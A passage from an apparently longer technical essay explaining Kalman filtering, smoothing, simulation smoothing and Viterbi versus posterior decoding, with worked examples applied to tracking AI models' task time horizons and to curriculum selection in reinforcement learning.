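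In the running example, a filter without drift would end at 183 minutes instead of 325. That is 109 days behind, and no higher than the estimate for GPT-5 with drift included. The right drift removes the lag because the prediction then grows as fast as the state.

But the lag returns if the pace changes and the filter's drift stays the same. Then g is the growth that the drift doesn't predict. With the example's average gap of 68 days and average measurement noise, the steady gain would be 0.41 and the lag 1.4 steps. If the true pace doubled, the unpredicted growth would be 0.52 doublings per step, so the estimate would eventually trail by 0.74 doublings, about 40% below the true horizon. Most of this error would build up within three readings. Positive surprises would also continue, and a tracker can use them to detect the change.

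Another remedy is to make the pace part of the state. The filter then has two gains, one for the level and one for the pace, so an unexpected score adjusts both. The lag eventually disappears after a change of pace, but the estimate becomes noisier because every lucky score also raises the estimated pace.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, is a filter with a fixed gain. After each game, a player's rating moves by a constant times the difference between the actual result and the expected one. Duffield and colleagues give the constant in chess as 10, 20 or 40, depending on the player's experience. With a constant of 20, a player with an expected score of 0.24 who beats an opponent rated 200 points higher goes up by 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points.

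Elo keeps no variance, so it gives no interval and can't adjust its gain to how uncertain a rating is. The same result moves the rating of a player returning after two years as much as that of one who played yesterday. Glicko, a later system, adds a variance that grows between games, so the first results after a long break count for more. Duffield and colleagues describe Glicko as close to an extended Kalman filter. A capability tracker needs this flexibility more than a chess federation does, because the gaps between releases vary widely.

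### The forward algorithm for regimes

If the state is a regime, such as slow or fast progress, the filter keeps a probability for each regime instead of a mean and variance. The forward algorithm alternates between predicting and correcting, as the Kalman filter does. It predicts by moving probability between regimes according to the chance of switching. It then corrects by multiplying each regime's probability by the probability of the new reading under that regime, and dividing by the total so that they sum to one.

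Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of switching regimes is 5% a month in either direction, and a tracker starts with a probability of 0.30 that progress is fast. Each month it records whether the best new model scored above the old trend, which happens with probability 0.7 in the fast regime and 0.4 in the slow one. Before the first result, the predicted probability of fast progress is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.32. If the score is above trend, each regime's probability is multiplied by its chance of producing that result, which gives 0.32 × 0.7 = 0.224 for fast and 0.68 × 0.4 = 0.272 for slow. The probability of fast progress becomes 0.224 / (0.224 + 0.272) = 0.45. It rises to 0.60 if the second month is also above trend, then falls to 0.41 if the third is below.

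The product of the totals used in the division is the probability of the whole series under the chosen settings. A tracker estimates those settings by maximising this probability, called the likelihood.

Estimating the regime and the capability level together makes the calculation harder. Each possible history of regimes needs its own Kalman filter, and with two regimes and ten readings there are 1,024 histories. Practical methods merge similar histories after each step, which makes the estimates somewhat less accurate.

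### Scores that don't fit a Gaussian model

The basic Kalman filter also requires the reading to be a linear function of the state, which a raw benchmark score is not. An extended Kalman filter replaces the curve relating score to state with its tangent at the predicted state. Near the benchmark's ceiling the tangent is almost flat, so the filter correctly gives scores there little weight.

The tangent can mislead when the prediction is far off. Suppose the filter predicts a score of 99% on the invented benchmark with slope 4, and the model gets 80%. Capability is 0.8 units lower than predicted according to the curve, but 4.8 units lower according to the tangent. A filter with an uncertain prediction would lower its estimate by most of those 4.8 units.

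*Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Kuang and Lin, 2025) reports a severe case of this problem. The paper tests filters on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of air convection, using infrequent noisy measurements of one of its three variables. The extended Kalman filter's typical error rose from 21.4 before it used each measurement to 71.1 afterwards. Reporting the same state every time would have been more accurate. A filter that calculated the effect of the curves more accurately had an error of 15.2 before using each measurement and 9.8 afterwards. Capability trends are much smoother than the Lorenz system, so a tracker is mostly at risk of this problem when scores are near 0% or 100%.

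A particle filter avoids the tangent approximation by representing the posterior with thousands of simulated states, called particles. It moves each particle forward with its own random process noise, then weights it by how probable the new reading would be if that particle were the true state. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. The particles can represent a distribution of any shape, but the simulation adds some noise to the estimate.

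Lopsided intervals are one reason to use a particle filter. Measured in doublings, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends about twice as far above the 12-hour reading as below it. If the measurement noise has that shape, the filtered estimate is about 9 hours, instead of the 8.5 hours that symmetric noise gives. The estimate moves closer to the reading because the prediction was below it, on the narrow side of the interval.

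### Tracking practice problems during AI training

AI researchers also use Kalman filters during training. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a language model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model learns little from problems it always or never solves, so the most useful ones have a success rate near 50%. Success rates change as the model improves. Dynamic Sampling finds suitable problems by having the model attempt many more than it needs, which takes up to seven times as many attempts. MoPPS predicts success rates from past attempts and discounts old results at a fixed rate.

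*Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead runs a separate Kalman filter for each problem. The latent state is the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), which follows a random walk without drift. Each reading is the log-odds of the success rate in eight attempts, with a noise variance of 1 / (8p(1 − p)). This variance is 0.5 when p is 50% and is capped at about 2.1 at the extremes. With the paper's starting variance of 1, the gain is about 0.67 for a problem of medium difficulty and 0.32 for a very easy or very hard one. The published equations cap the noise but not the reading. Since the log-odds are infinite after zero or eight successes, the code presumably limits the reading too.

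The process noise depends on how much the last training step changed the model's weights, since a bigger change probably shifts the success rates more. The main equation uses the size of the change, while a later test uses its square. If the model hasn't just attempted a problem, the estimate for that problem stays the same, but the estimate's variance grows.

The method chooses the next problems using a score, which is the average of p(1 − p) over each filter's posterior, where p is the success rate. The quantity p(1 − p) is highest when p is 50%. A problem with an estimated success rate of 95% scores 0.05 if the estimate is certain and 0.08 if its standard deviation is 2 on the log-odds scale, so neglected problems with very high or low estimated success rates can be chosen again. For a problem estimated at 50%, uncertainty can only lower the score, contrary to Zhu and colleagues' claim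 that uncertainty always raises it.

They trained four models and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Dynamic Sampling used between 1.0 and 2.3 million attempts, and the other methods used 296,000.

| Model trained | Random choice | MoPPS | Dynamic Sampling | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.1% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.9% | 50.1% | 50.8% | 51.7% |
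| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.1% | 48.2% | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% | 56.3% | 61.3% | 62.2% |

The savings are more convincing than the small leads over Dynamic Sampling, some of which could be chance. On one model, the filter's predictions missed the observed success rates by about 0.15 on average, compared with 0.40 for MoPPS. An error of 0.15 is close to the minimum, because even if a problem's true success rate were 50% and the filter predicted exactly that, the rate observed over eight attempts would differ from it by 0.14 on average. MoPPS's error is larger partly because it deliberately uses random draws in its predictions.

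Tying the process noise q to the weight changes also helped. With a constant q, accuracy on the smallest model fell from 73.8% to 72.6%. Someone tracking capabilities could similarly raise q after a known event, such as the introduction of a new training method, provided they set the rule before seeing the scores.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that separate filters don't use what similar problems have in common. If the model improves at one kind of geometry problem, the estimates for other problems of that kind don't change until the model attempts them. The filters also lack drift, so the estimates for problems the model isn't attempting fall behind as it improves.

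### Uses and failures of the filtered estimate

Later scores can't change a filtered estimate, so it is the right record of what the evidence supported at the time. This makes it suitable for making any decision at that time, and for checking afterwards whether the decision was reasonable.

The settings have to come from the same period, though, and the drift in the running example dates from January 2026, after all five releases. With the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated in March 2025, the filter would have ended at 263 minutes instead of 325.

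A wrong ratio of q to r can go unnoticed for a long time. In the example, the final estimate is 319 minutes with q = 0 and 327 with q ten times its assumed value, because Claude Opus 4.5 happened to score close to the prediction. If it had scored 640 minutes, the estimate would have been 349 minutes with q = 0, 429 with the assumed q and 571 with the larger one. Even with the actual score, the stated uncertainty depends on q, and the standard deviation is 0.20 doublings at q = 0 and 0.48 at the larger value. Kuang and Lin argue for judging filters on their stated uncertainty as well as their average error, since an accurate estimate with a misleading interval can still lead to bad decisions.

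Outliers can distort the estimate because the correction is proportional to the gap between the reading and the prediction. If someone had mistakenly entered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 3,200 minutes, the estimate would have jumped to 811 minutes. A tracker can set aside readings more than, say, three expected standard deviations from the prediction, and this one would be nearly five away. But a real breakthrough could produce a similar reading at first, so it is better to check the reading and repeat the test than to drop it automatically.

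Errors that the models share are harder to spot because they don't produce surprises. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns about one source of such errors, the mix of tasks. Suppose each reading's error includes a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. That part passes into the estimate in full because the weights on the readings sum to one. The final estimate would then have a standard deviation of 0.43 doublings, not the 0.34 that the filter gives by treating the errors as independent. A tracker can add the shared error to the state as a second unknown, but its size would have to come from outside the series, for instance from testing the same models on different tasks.

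## Smoothing: the estimate revised by later results

A smoother revises each filtered estimate using the results that came after it. If the next few models all score higher than the filter predicted, the frontier was probably already higher than it looked, so the smoother raises the earlier estimates. Moving averages are also called "smoothing", but they apply the same weights at every point. The smoother in a state-space model calculates its weights from q, r and the dates, and gives an interval with each estimate.

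### The backward pass

Rauch, Tung and Striebel published the standard smoother in 1965, five years after Kalman's filter. It makes two passes through the data. The forward pass is the Kalman filter, except that the tracker now keeps the estimate m, its variance V, the predicted state and the prediction variance P for every date. The backward pass starts at the newest date and works towards the oldest. Chiani, Petris and Win (2026), in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter*, give its formulas for any number of latent states. With a single state, and with s and S for the smoothed estimate and its variance, they become:

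1. Smoothing gain: G = V / P at the next date
2. Smoothed estimate: s = m + G × (s at the next date − predicted state at the next date)
3. Smoothed variance: S = V + G² × (S at the next date − P at the next date)

The bracket in the second line is the best estimate of the next state, given all the data, minus the filter's prediction of it. *PoSTCache* (2026), which borrows the method for diffusion models, a type of generative AI, describes the backward pass as carrying this discrepancy back to revise the earlier estimate. The gain G is the fraction carried back. P at the next date is V plus the process noise in between, so G is the share of the prediction's variance that was already there at the earlier date. G is close to one after a short gap, when most of the discrepancy probably comes from an error in the earlier estimate, and smaller after a long gap, when the state has had time to move.

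The backward pass doesn't use the readings again, because the filtered estimates already contain everything it needs from them. It doesn't depend on Gaussian noise either. Chiani and colleagues derive both passes from one large least-squares problem for all the states together, with the filter as the first half of the solution and the smoother as the second.

### The five models again

In the running example, the smoother starts from the filtered estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 8.346 on the log₂ scale, or 325 minutes. The filter had predicted 8.362. For GPT-5, V is 0.091 and P at the next date is 0.189, so G is 0.48. The smoothed estimate for GPT-5 is 7.530 + 0.48 × (8.346 − 8.362) = 7.522, or 184 minutes. The smoother then uses 7.522 to correct the estimate for Claude Opus 4, and continues back to the first model.

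| Model | Filtered estimate | G | Smoothed estimate | Smoothed 95% interval | Standard deviation, filtered → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 0.81 | 72 | 50–104 | 0.44 → 0.27 |
| o3 | 104 | 0.73 | 99 | 73–135 | 0.29 → 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 114 | 0.49 | 118 | 87–161 | 0.26 → 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 185 | 0.48 | 184 | 127–266 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 325 | – | 325 | 206–515 | 0.34 → 0.34 |

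The first estimate, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, changes most because the filter used only that model's own reading, and the four later readings all suggest that 60 minutes was low for the frontier at the time. The estimate for o3 falls because Claude Opus 4, five weeks later, scored below the prediction. GPT-5's estimate hardly moves because Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost exactly as predicted, but its standard deviation still falls. As in the filter, the variances depend on the dates and the noise settings, not the scores.

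The filtered estimate for o3 weights o3's own reading at 64% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 36%, using the drift to bring the older reading up to date. The smoothed estimate weights o3's reading at 38%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 21%, Claude Opus 4's at 24%, GPT-5's at 10% and Claude Opus 4.5's at 7%.

A surprising new score therefore changes all the earlier estimates, but it changes older ones less. If Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 640 minutes instead of 320, the smoothed estimate for GPT-5 would have risen from 184 minutes to 210, while the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have risen only from 72 to 75. Mistaken scores also affect earlier estimates in this way. The mistyped score of 3,200 minutes from the filtering example would have raised the smoothed estimate for GPT-5 to 285 minutes, even though GPT-5 was released three and a half months before the model with the wrong score.

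The smoothed estimates also grow more slowly than the raw scores. From the first model to the last, they double every 126 days, compared with 113 days for the raw scores. This is partly because the smoother assumes a doubling time of 131 days and pulls the estimates towards that figure, so the 126-day result is not independent evidence for the assumption.

### The newest estimate

The filtered and smoothed estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 are both 325 minutes. They would match whatever the readings were, because at the newest date both estimates use all the data, and the same model with the same settings must give the same posterior. Smoothing therefore can't improve an estimate of today's capability, but a better test, a better model or better settings could.

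The estimate can change once there is a result for another model. Adding Claude Opus 4.6's reading of 12 hours raises the smoothed estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 325 to about 340 minutes, though this calculation is as rough as the earlier one for that model. On a chart of smoothed estimates, the last point is therefore a filtered estimate, the few before it are partly revised, and only the older ones have settled.

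If the tracker re-estimates the drift, q or r whenever new data arrive, today's estimate can change, but its filtered and smoothed values change by the same amount.

### How much precision smoothing adds

For a long series with equally spaced readings, a short formula gives the benefit. Far from both ends, S is the same at every date, so the third formula becomes S = V + G²(S − P). Because P = V / G, this simplifies to

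S = V / (1 + G)

G can't exceed one, so smoothing at most halves the variance and cuts the standard deviation by at most 29%. With q again as the process-noise variance per step, the smoothed variance is qr / √(q² + 4qr).

| q/r | Filtered variance | Smoothed variance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095r | 0.050r | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.270r | 0.156r | 42% |
| 1 | 0.618r | 0.447r | 28% |

Smoothing helps most when the state moves slowly compared with the measurement noise. Readings from well before and well after a date then both carry information about the state on that date, and the later ones are nearly as informative as the earlier ones. When the state moves quickly, most of the information comes from the reading on the date itself. The filter already uses that reading, so smoothing adds little.

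The limit of one half doesn't apply near the start of a series, where the filter has few or no earlier readings. Smoothing reduces the variance by 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 19% for GPT-5, because GPT-5 has just one later reading.

It also doesn't apply to quantities that the indicators don't measure directly. Chiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves along a line and reports its position, but not its speed, every half second. After the first report, the filter estimates its position at 1.81 metres and its speed at 3.92 metres per second. The second report places the robot half a metre further along than predicted. The smoother then revises the earlier position only slightly, to 1.89 metres, but raises the earlier speed to 4.66 metres per second. The variance of the position falls by 18% and the variance of the speed by 71%. Benchmarks similarly measure the level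 of capability but not its pace, so for a capability tracker with a wandering slope, later results should improve estimates of past pace much more than estimates of past levels.

These gains all depend on the model being right. In Kuang and Lin's test on the Lorenz system, their accurate method had a typical error of 9.8 when filtering and 9.6 when smoothing, so the later data helped a little. The next best method approximated the system's curves less well, and its error rose from 12.5 when filtering to 14.9 when smoothing. It did worse despite having more data because the backward pass carried its approximation errors into the earlier estimates.

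Smoothing also does not remove errors that the AI models share, because the weights on the readings still sum to one, as they do in the filter. With a shared error of 0.3 doublings, the standard deviation of the smoothed estimate for o3 would be 0.34 instead of the 0.23 in the table.

### Fixed-lag smoothing

Full smoothing is inconvenient for a published tracker because no past value is ever final. Fixed-lag smoothing is a compromise in which the tracker publishes the smoothed estimate for a date only after a set number of further readings, and then does not revise it.

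Most of the benefit comes early. In a long, evenly spaced series, L further readings give the tracker a share 1 − G²ᴸ of the full variance reduction. With q/r = 0.1, that share is 47% after one reading, 72% after two and 85% after three. With q/r = 1, it is 85% after one reading. With q/r = 0.01, it is only 18% after one, so a short lag helps little when capability moves very slowly relative to the noise.

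The estimate for o3 starts at 104 minutes, drops to 97 after Claude Opus 4, rises to 99 after GPT-5 and stays there after Claude Opus 4.5. A lag of two releases would therefore have been enough to reach the 99-minute estimate, but it would have taken almost four months. That is too long for someone who has to decide about the current frontier, but it hardly matters for an annual review of progress.

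A fixed lag also makes the published values comparable, except near the start and end, because each settled value uses the same number of later readings. I'd still publish the filtered value next to each smoothed one, since the difference shows how far early estimates tend to be off.

### The forward-backward algorithm for regimes

*Hidden Markov Models and the Bayes Filter in Categorical Probability* (2024) derives the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother as the Gaussian case of a more general smoother for hidden Markov models. When the state is a regime, the usual version is the forward-backward algorithm. Its forward pass is the filter for regimes, and its backward pass computes the probability of the later results given each regime on each date. Multiplying the two for each regime and dividing by the sum across regimes gives the smoothed probabilities.

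The earlier example had a 5% monthly chance of switching, and a new model scored above trend with probability 0.7 in the fast regime and 0.4 in the slow one. The results were above, above and below trend, and the filtered probabilities of fast progress were 0.45, 0.60 and 0.41. For the second month, the only later result is the below-trend score in the third. If progress was fast in month two, the probability of that score is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.315. If progress was slow, it is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.585. The smoothed probability of fast progress in month two is therefore

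(0.60 × 0.315) / (0.60 × 0.315 + 0.40 × 0.585) = 0.44

The three smoothed probabilities of fast progress are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.41. In the second month, a tracker would have reported that fast progress was more likely than not. A month later, the same model's estimates are nearly flat and below one half for all three months. Both reports follow correctly from the data available when they were made.

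*On the Forward Filtering Backward Smoothing particle approximations of the smoothing distribution* (2009) explains that the posterior has a closed form mainly when the model is linear and Gaussian or when the state has finitely many values. Other models need approximations, such as a backward pass over the simulated states of a particle filter.

### Why the smoothed curve is too smooth

Each point on a chart of smoothed estimates is an average over all the histories that fit the data. Averaging removes movements that the data can't determine, so the curve is steadier than any one of those histories is likely to be, although people tend to read it as a picture of what happened.

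By the law of total variance, the variance of an unknown quantity equals the average variance left after seeing the data plus the variance of the estimates. The variance of the estimates is therefore smaller than that of the quantity by exactly that remaining variance. For the random walk, the true change from one date to the next has variance q around the drift, while the change in the smoothed estimate has variance q² / √(q² + 4qr). With q/r = 0.1, the smoothed changes have only 16% of the variance of the true ones and 40% of the standard deviation. Even with q/r = 1, they have 45% of the variance.

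Smoothing distorts sudden changes most. If capability jumps between two dates and the tracker uses the random-walk model with q/r = 0.1, the smoothed curve will, on average, have risen by 42% of the jump at the last date before it and by 58% at the first date after. A reader would see a gradual acceleration that began several readings too early.

The interval around the curve doesn't solve this. Laine (2019), in *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series Analysis*, notes that the smoother gives a separate distribution for each date, whereas questions about trends concern the joint distribution over the whole period. Readers can't work out from separate intervals for August and November how much capability may have grown between them, because the errors at the two dates are correlated.

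### Sampling whole histories

The remedy is to draw many complete histories from the posterior, compute the quantity of interest for each, and only then summarise the results. Statisticians call this simulation smoothing. *Conditionally linear, matrix normal state space models* (2026) traces it to several papers from 1994 onwards, including Carter and Kohn (1994) and Durbin and Koopman (2002).

Carter and Kohn's method runs the filter forward and then samples backwards. It draws the last state from its filtered distribution, then draws each earlier state from a Gaussian with mean m + G × (the state just drawn − its predicted value) and variance (1 − G)V. Suppose the draw for Claude Opus 4.5 is 8.60, or 388 minutes, somewhat above the estimate of 325. The mean for GPT-5 is then 7.530 + 0.48 × (8.60 − 8.362) = 7.644, or 200 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.22 doublings. A high draw at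 one date makes a high draw at the previous date more likely, so each sampled history is consistent from one date to the next. *Bayesian State-Space Modeling and Model-Based Counterfactual Analysis of Dynamic Income Distributions* (2026) prefers this method because it draws the whole history in one exact pass, instead of proposing and adjusting one state at a time.

Durbin and Koopman's method needs nothing beyond an ordinary smoother. In Laine's account, the steps are as follows:

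1. Simulate an artificial history from the model, along with artificial readings of it.
2. Smooth the artificial readings as if they were real.
3. Subtract the result from the artificial history, which gives the error that the smoother made.
4. Add this error to the smoothed estimates from the real data.

This works because, in a linear Gaussian model, the distribution of the smoother's errors doesn't depend on what the readings were.

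In the running example, the smoothed curve is steepest in the first of the four gaps, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, where it grows by 3.2 doublings a year. In sampled histories, the steepest gap averages about 4.3 doublings a year, and it is the first gap in little more than a third of them. Reading the peak rate off the smoothed curve would therefore understate it and give far too much confidence about when it occurred. The 4.3 figure is only as reliable as the assumed q. With q = 0, every sampled history would grow at the drift of 2.8 doublings a year throughout.

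Crossing dates need the same treatment. The smoothed curve passes two hours about three days after the release of Claude Opus 4. At that point the state has a standard deviation of 0.23 doublings, which is 30 days of expected growth, so the sampled histories cross at widely different dates. Some cross more than once because this simple model lets the frontier fall, so the tracker has to define the crossing date as the first crossing.

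Laine also recommends using a different plausible set of noise settings for each sampled history, so that the results reflect uncertainty about q and r. In his example with simulated data, the best-fitting settings put one movement variance very close to zero, much like the pile-up problem. Sampling the settings instead kept a range of values consistent with the data.

### Records set by noisy scores

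Frontier charts have a further bias because they usually keep only the models that set a record. If five models are equally capable and their scores have independent Gaussian errors, the best score will be 1.16 standard deviations too high on average. With the typical measurement noise in the running example, that is about half a doubling, or more than two months of growth. The bias increases with the number of models, reaching 1.87 standard deviations for twenty equally capable models, so a frontier of raw records can rise just because companies release more models.

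A state-space model that uses all the readings reduces the problem, because it gives a lucky high score only part of the weight. In the running example, keeping only record scores would drop Claude Opus 4, and that alone would raise the smoothed estimate for o3 from 99 to 105 minutes and the final estimate from 325 to 339.

The four-axis version of the ECI computes its frontier in a way that resembles simulation smoothing. Each draw from its posterior contains one plausible set of abilities for all the models. In each draw, the researchers take the highest ability so far at each date, which they call the record envelope. A model that leads in one draw may not lead in another, so the spread of the envelopes includes uncertainty about which model held the record. The researchers then find the date at which each envelope reaches a given human level, and summarise those dates at the end.

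Computing the record on each draw removes the bias only if the prior pulls extreme scores back by the right amount. Suppose the posterior for each of the five equal models is instead centred on its score, with the measurement noise as its spread. Each draw then adds more noise to the error already in the score, and the average record is 1.64 standard deviations too high, which is worse than using the raw scores. In this example, a prior that treated the five models as equally capable would remove the bias completely.

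The four-axis model has some of this protection because its soft prior ties each release to others in the same family. The researchers also left out models whose ability on an axis had a posterior standard deviation of 0.33 or more, which keeps poorly measured models from setting the record by chance. However, they made an exception for selected frontier releases. Recent frontier models often have few scores and are the most likely to set the latest record, so some upward bias may remain at the end of the envelope.

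## The most likely path

Sampled histories show how much the past could have varied, but many readers want a single account of what happened. The most likely path provides one, and a tracker has to compare whole histories to find it.

### The Viterbi algorithm

Comparing every history soon becomes impractical, because two regimes that can switch in either direction have about 1.1 trillion possible histories over forty quarters. Andrew Viterbi published a shortcut in 1967 as a way to decode messages sent over noisy channels. If the most likely history is in the fast regime in quarter 10, its first ten quarters must be the most likely way to reach that regime in that quarter, since otherwise a likelier beginning would make a likelier history. The algorithm therefore needs to keep only the most likely history ending in each regime at each quarter.

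1. For each state at the first date, multiply its initial probability by the probability of the first reading in that state. This is the state's score.
2. For each state at the next date, multiply the score of every possible predecessor by the probability of moving from it to the new state. Keep the largest product, store which predecessor it came from, and multiply by the probability of the new reading.
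3. At the last date, pick the state with the highest score and follow the stored predecessors back to the start.

The forward algorithm for filtering is almost the same, but it adds up the products in step 2 instead of keeping the largest. Mösching, Li and Munk (2023) state in *Quick Adaptive Ternary Segmentation* that the Viterbi algorithm's computing time is proportional to the number of dates times the square of the number of states. For forty quarters and two regimes, the algorithm therefore calculates about 160 products instead of making a trillion comparisons. In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because the product of many probabilities becomes too small for a computer to store.

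### A two-regime example

Suppose progress is slow before quarter 1. Each quarter, slow progress turns fast with probability 0.2, and fast progress stays fast. The frontier makes a large gain in a quarter with probability 0.4 when progress is slow and 0.7 when it is fast. The gains in the three quarters are small, large and large.

In quarter 1, the score for slow is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the score for fast is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Two paths lead to the fast regime in quarter 2. Switching from slow gives 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.096, and staying fast gives 0.06 × 1 = 0.06. The algorithm keeps the higher score, stores "slow" as the predecessor, and multiplies the score by 0.7 for the large gain.

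| Quarter | Gain | Score for slow | Score for fast | Stored predecessor of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | 0.480 | 0.060 | slow |
| 2 | large | 0.154 | 0.067 | slow |
| 3 | large | 0.0492 | 0.0470 | fast |

The best path to the slow state always comes from the slow state in the previous quarter. In quarter 3, slow scores slightly higher than fast, so the Viterbi path, traced back from there, is slow in all three quarters.

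This example is small enough to check by listing every history. Only four are possible, because a fast trend never slows down again.

| History | Posterior probability | Expected number of wrong quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Never fast | 0.334 | 1.39 |
| Fast from quarter 3 | 0.146 | 1.05 |
| Fast from quarter 2 | 0.320 | 1.01 |
| Fast from quarter 1 | 0.200 | 1.61 |

"Never fast" is the most probable history, so Viterbi labels quarter 3 slow. But the other three histories are all fast in quarter 3, and their probabilities add up to 0.67, so the quarter is twice as likely to be fast as slow. The results differ because Viterbi picks the single most probable history, and the probability of fast progress is split among three histories with different starting dates.

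The filtered probabilities of fast progress for the three quarters are 0.11, 0.42 and 0.67. The smoothed probabilities, computed with the forward-backward algorithm, are 0.20, 0.52 and 0.67. Posterior decoding takes the more probable regime in each quarter from the smoothed probabilities, which gives slow, fast, fast. This happens to be the history "fast from quarter 2", whose probability is only 0.014 below that of the path found by the Viterbi algorithm.

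Because the margin is so narrow, a small change in the assumptions or one more observation can alter the reported path. If the quarterly chance of turning fast were 0.21 instead of 0.20, the Viterbi path would become "fast from quarter 2", while the smoothed probability for that quarter would only rise from 0.52 to 0.53. A large gain in a fourth quarter would also change the path to "fast from quarter 2", relabelling two past quarters, whose smoothed probabilities would rise to 0.59 and 0.75. Kuljus and Lember (2018), in *Asymptotic risks of Viterbi segmentation*, note that one more observation often changes the best path, and that posterior decoding has the same problem. They show that for many models in which regimes can recur, the early part of the Viterbi path eventually stops changing. The latest part, which a tracker's readers care about most, can still change.

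### Which errors count

A loss function assigns a penalty to each possible error, and the best estimate is the one with the lowest expected penalty. Lember and Koloydenko (2010) use loss functions to explain why the two methods disagree in *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models*.

Viterbi picks the history with the lowest chance of containing any error, so it counts one wrong quarter as just as bad as three. In the example, it ranks "never fast", which has a 0.666 chance of containing an error, above "fast from quarter 2", which has a 0.680 chance. Posterior decoding minimises the expected number of wrong quarters, and its history has 1.01 expected errors compared with 1.39 for Viterbi's.

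The Viterbi loss suits a password or a coded message, which a single mistake may make useless. It suits a record of AI progress less well, because a history that dates the start of fast progress one quarter late is still mostly right. Under a loss where calling a fast quarter slow is twice as bad as calling a slow quarter fast, the tracker should report a quarter as fast whenever the smoothed probability that it was fast exceeds one third.

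The most probable history can also be unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of twenty tosses is twenty heads, although a typical sequence has about twelve. Lember and Koloydenko use a biased coin to make the same point about Viterbi paths. If slow progress is somewhat more common than fast and the data are weak, the most likely path may be slow throughout, even though most plausible histories contain some fast periods.

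More data does not necessarily eliminate Viterbi's errors. Kuljus and Lember prove that, under fairly general conditions, the share of dates that Viterbi gets wrong approaches a constant as the series gets longer, and that this constant depends on the model. The share for posterior decoding also approaches a constant, which is no higher. A tracker can estimate both constants by simulating long series from its own model.

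Lember and Koloydenko compared posterior decoding with Viterbi decoding on 25,713 proteins. The observations were the amino acids in each protein, and the hidden states were six kinds of local structure, such as the middle of a long helix. To decode each protein, they used a model estimated from all the others. Posterior decoding was more accurate for 85% of the proteins and Viterbi for 11%. Posterior decoding got 46% of all positions wrong, and Viterbi got 60% wrong.

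Both error rates are high because the model was deliberately simple. When the researchers simulated data from fitted models, so that the model was correct, the gap shrank from about 14 percentage points to 7. Some of Viterbi's disadvantage on the real proteins probably came from the model's errors. The gap should also be smaller for a tracker with two regimes than for one with six, because with fewer states the methods have fewer ways to give different answers.

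### Forbidden sequences and hybrid decoders

Posterior decoding has the opposite fault. It chooses each state separately, so the resulting path may include a transition that is impossible under the model. This can't happen in the two-regime example, where the smoothed probability of fast progress never falls from one quarter to the next. But suppose a tracker adds a "ramp-up" regime and assumes that progress can't go from slow to fast without at least one quarter of ramp-up. Suppose also that the posterior probabilities over two quarters are as follows.

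| Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 0.20 |
| slow | ramp-up | 0.20 |
| ramp-up | fast | 0.32 |
| fast | fast | 0.28 |

The most probable regime is slow in quarter 1, at 0.40, and fast in quarter 2, at 0.60. Posterior decoding therefore gives a jump from slow to fast, which is impossible under the model. Viterbi gives ramp-up followed by fast. In the protein data, posterior decoding was more accurate but produced an impossible sequence 74% of the time.

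An obvious fix, suggested in an influential 1989 tutorial on hidden Markov models, is to maximise the expected number of correctly labelled pairs of neighbouring dates. Lember and Koloydenko found that this still gave an impossible sequence for 71% of the proteins. For 7%, it gave an impossible sequence when ordinary posterior decoding had given a possible one.

They propose hybrid criteria instead. Soop and Lember (2025), in *Branch-and-bound method for calculating Viterbi path in triplet Markov models*, write the standard version as the path that maximises

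the sum over dates of ln p(xₜ | all data) + C × ln p(whole path | all data)

The first term rewards states that are probable at their own dates, and the second rewards histories that are probable as a whole. With C = 0 the result is posterior decoding, and with a large enough C it is the Viterbi path. Any C above zero rules out impossible sequences, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. As C increases, the chosen path becomes more probable as a whole, but its states become less probable individually. Once the smoothed probabilities are known, a recursion much like Viterbi's finds the best path for any C.

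In the two-regime example, the hybrid gives "fast from quarter 2" for every C up to about 17, so it gives "never fast" only under an extreme preference for the whole path. Lember and Koloydenko also describe in detail a protein with a typical gap between the two methods. Posterior decoding was wrong at 45.6% of the protein's positions and gave an impossible sequence. A hybrid with a small C gave a possible sequence and was wrong at 47.0%, only 1.4 percentage points more, while Viterbi was wrong at 56.4%.

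The Viterbi algorithm also stops working if the model has a second hidden state that the tracker doesn't want to report. For example, a model might include both the regime of progress and whether companies are currently training towards the benchmark. The most likely history of both together is easy to find, but dropping the second state from it doesn't generally leave the most likely history of the regime. Finding that requires adding up, for each history of the regime, the probabilities of all the histories of the second state. Soop and Lember describe this problem as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Their method searches more efficiently than trying every path, but can still take a lot of computation. The smoothed probability of each regime at each date remains easy to compute, because the tracker can add up the second state one date at a time.

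### Continuous capability levels

If the state is a capability level instead of a regime, the most likely path is the peak of a probability density. In the random-walk model with drift, the logarithm of the posterior density is, apart from a constant,

−½ × the sum over readings of (yₜ − xₜ)²/rₜ − ½ × the sum over steps of (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ − growthₜ)²/qₜ

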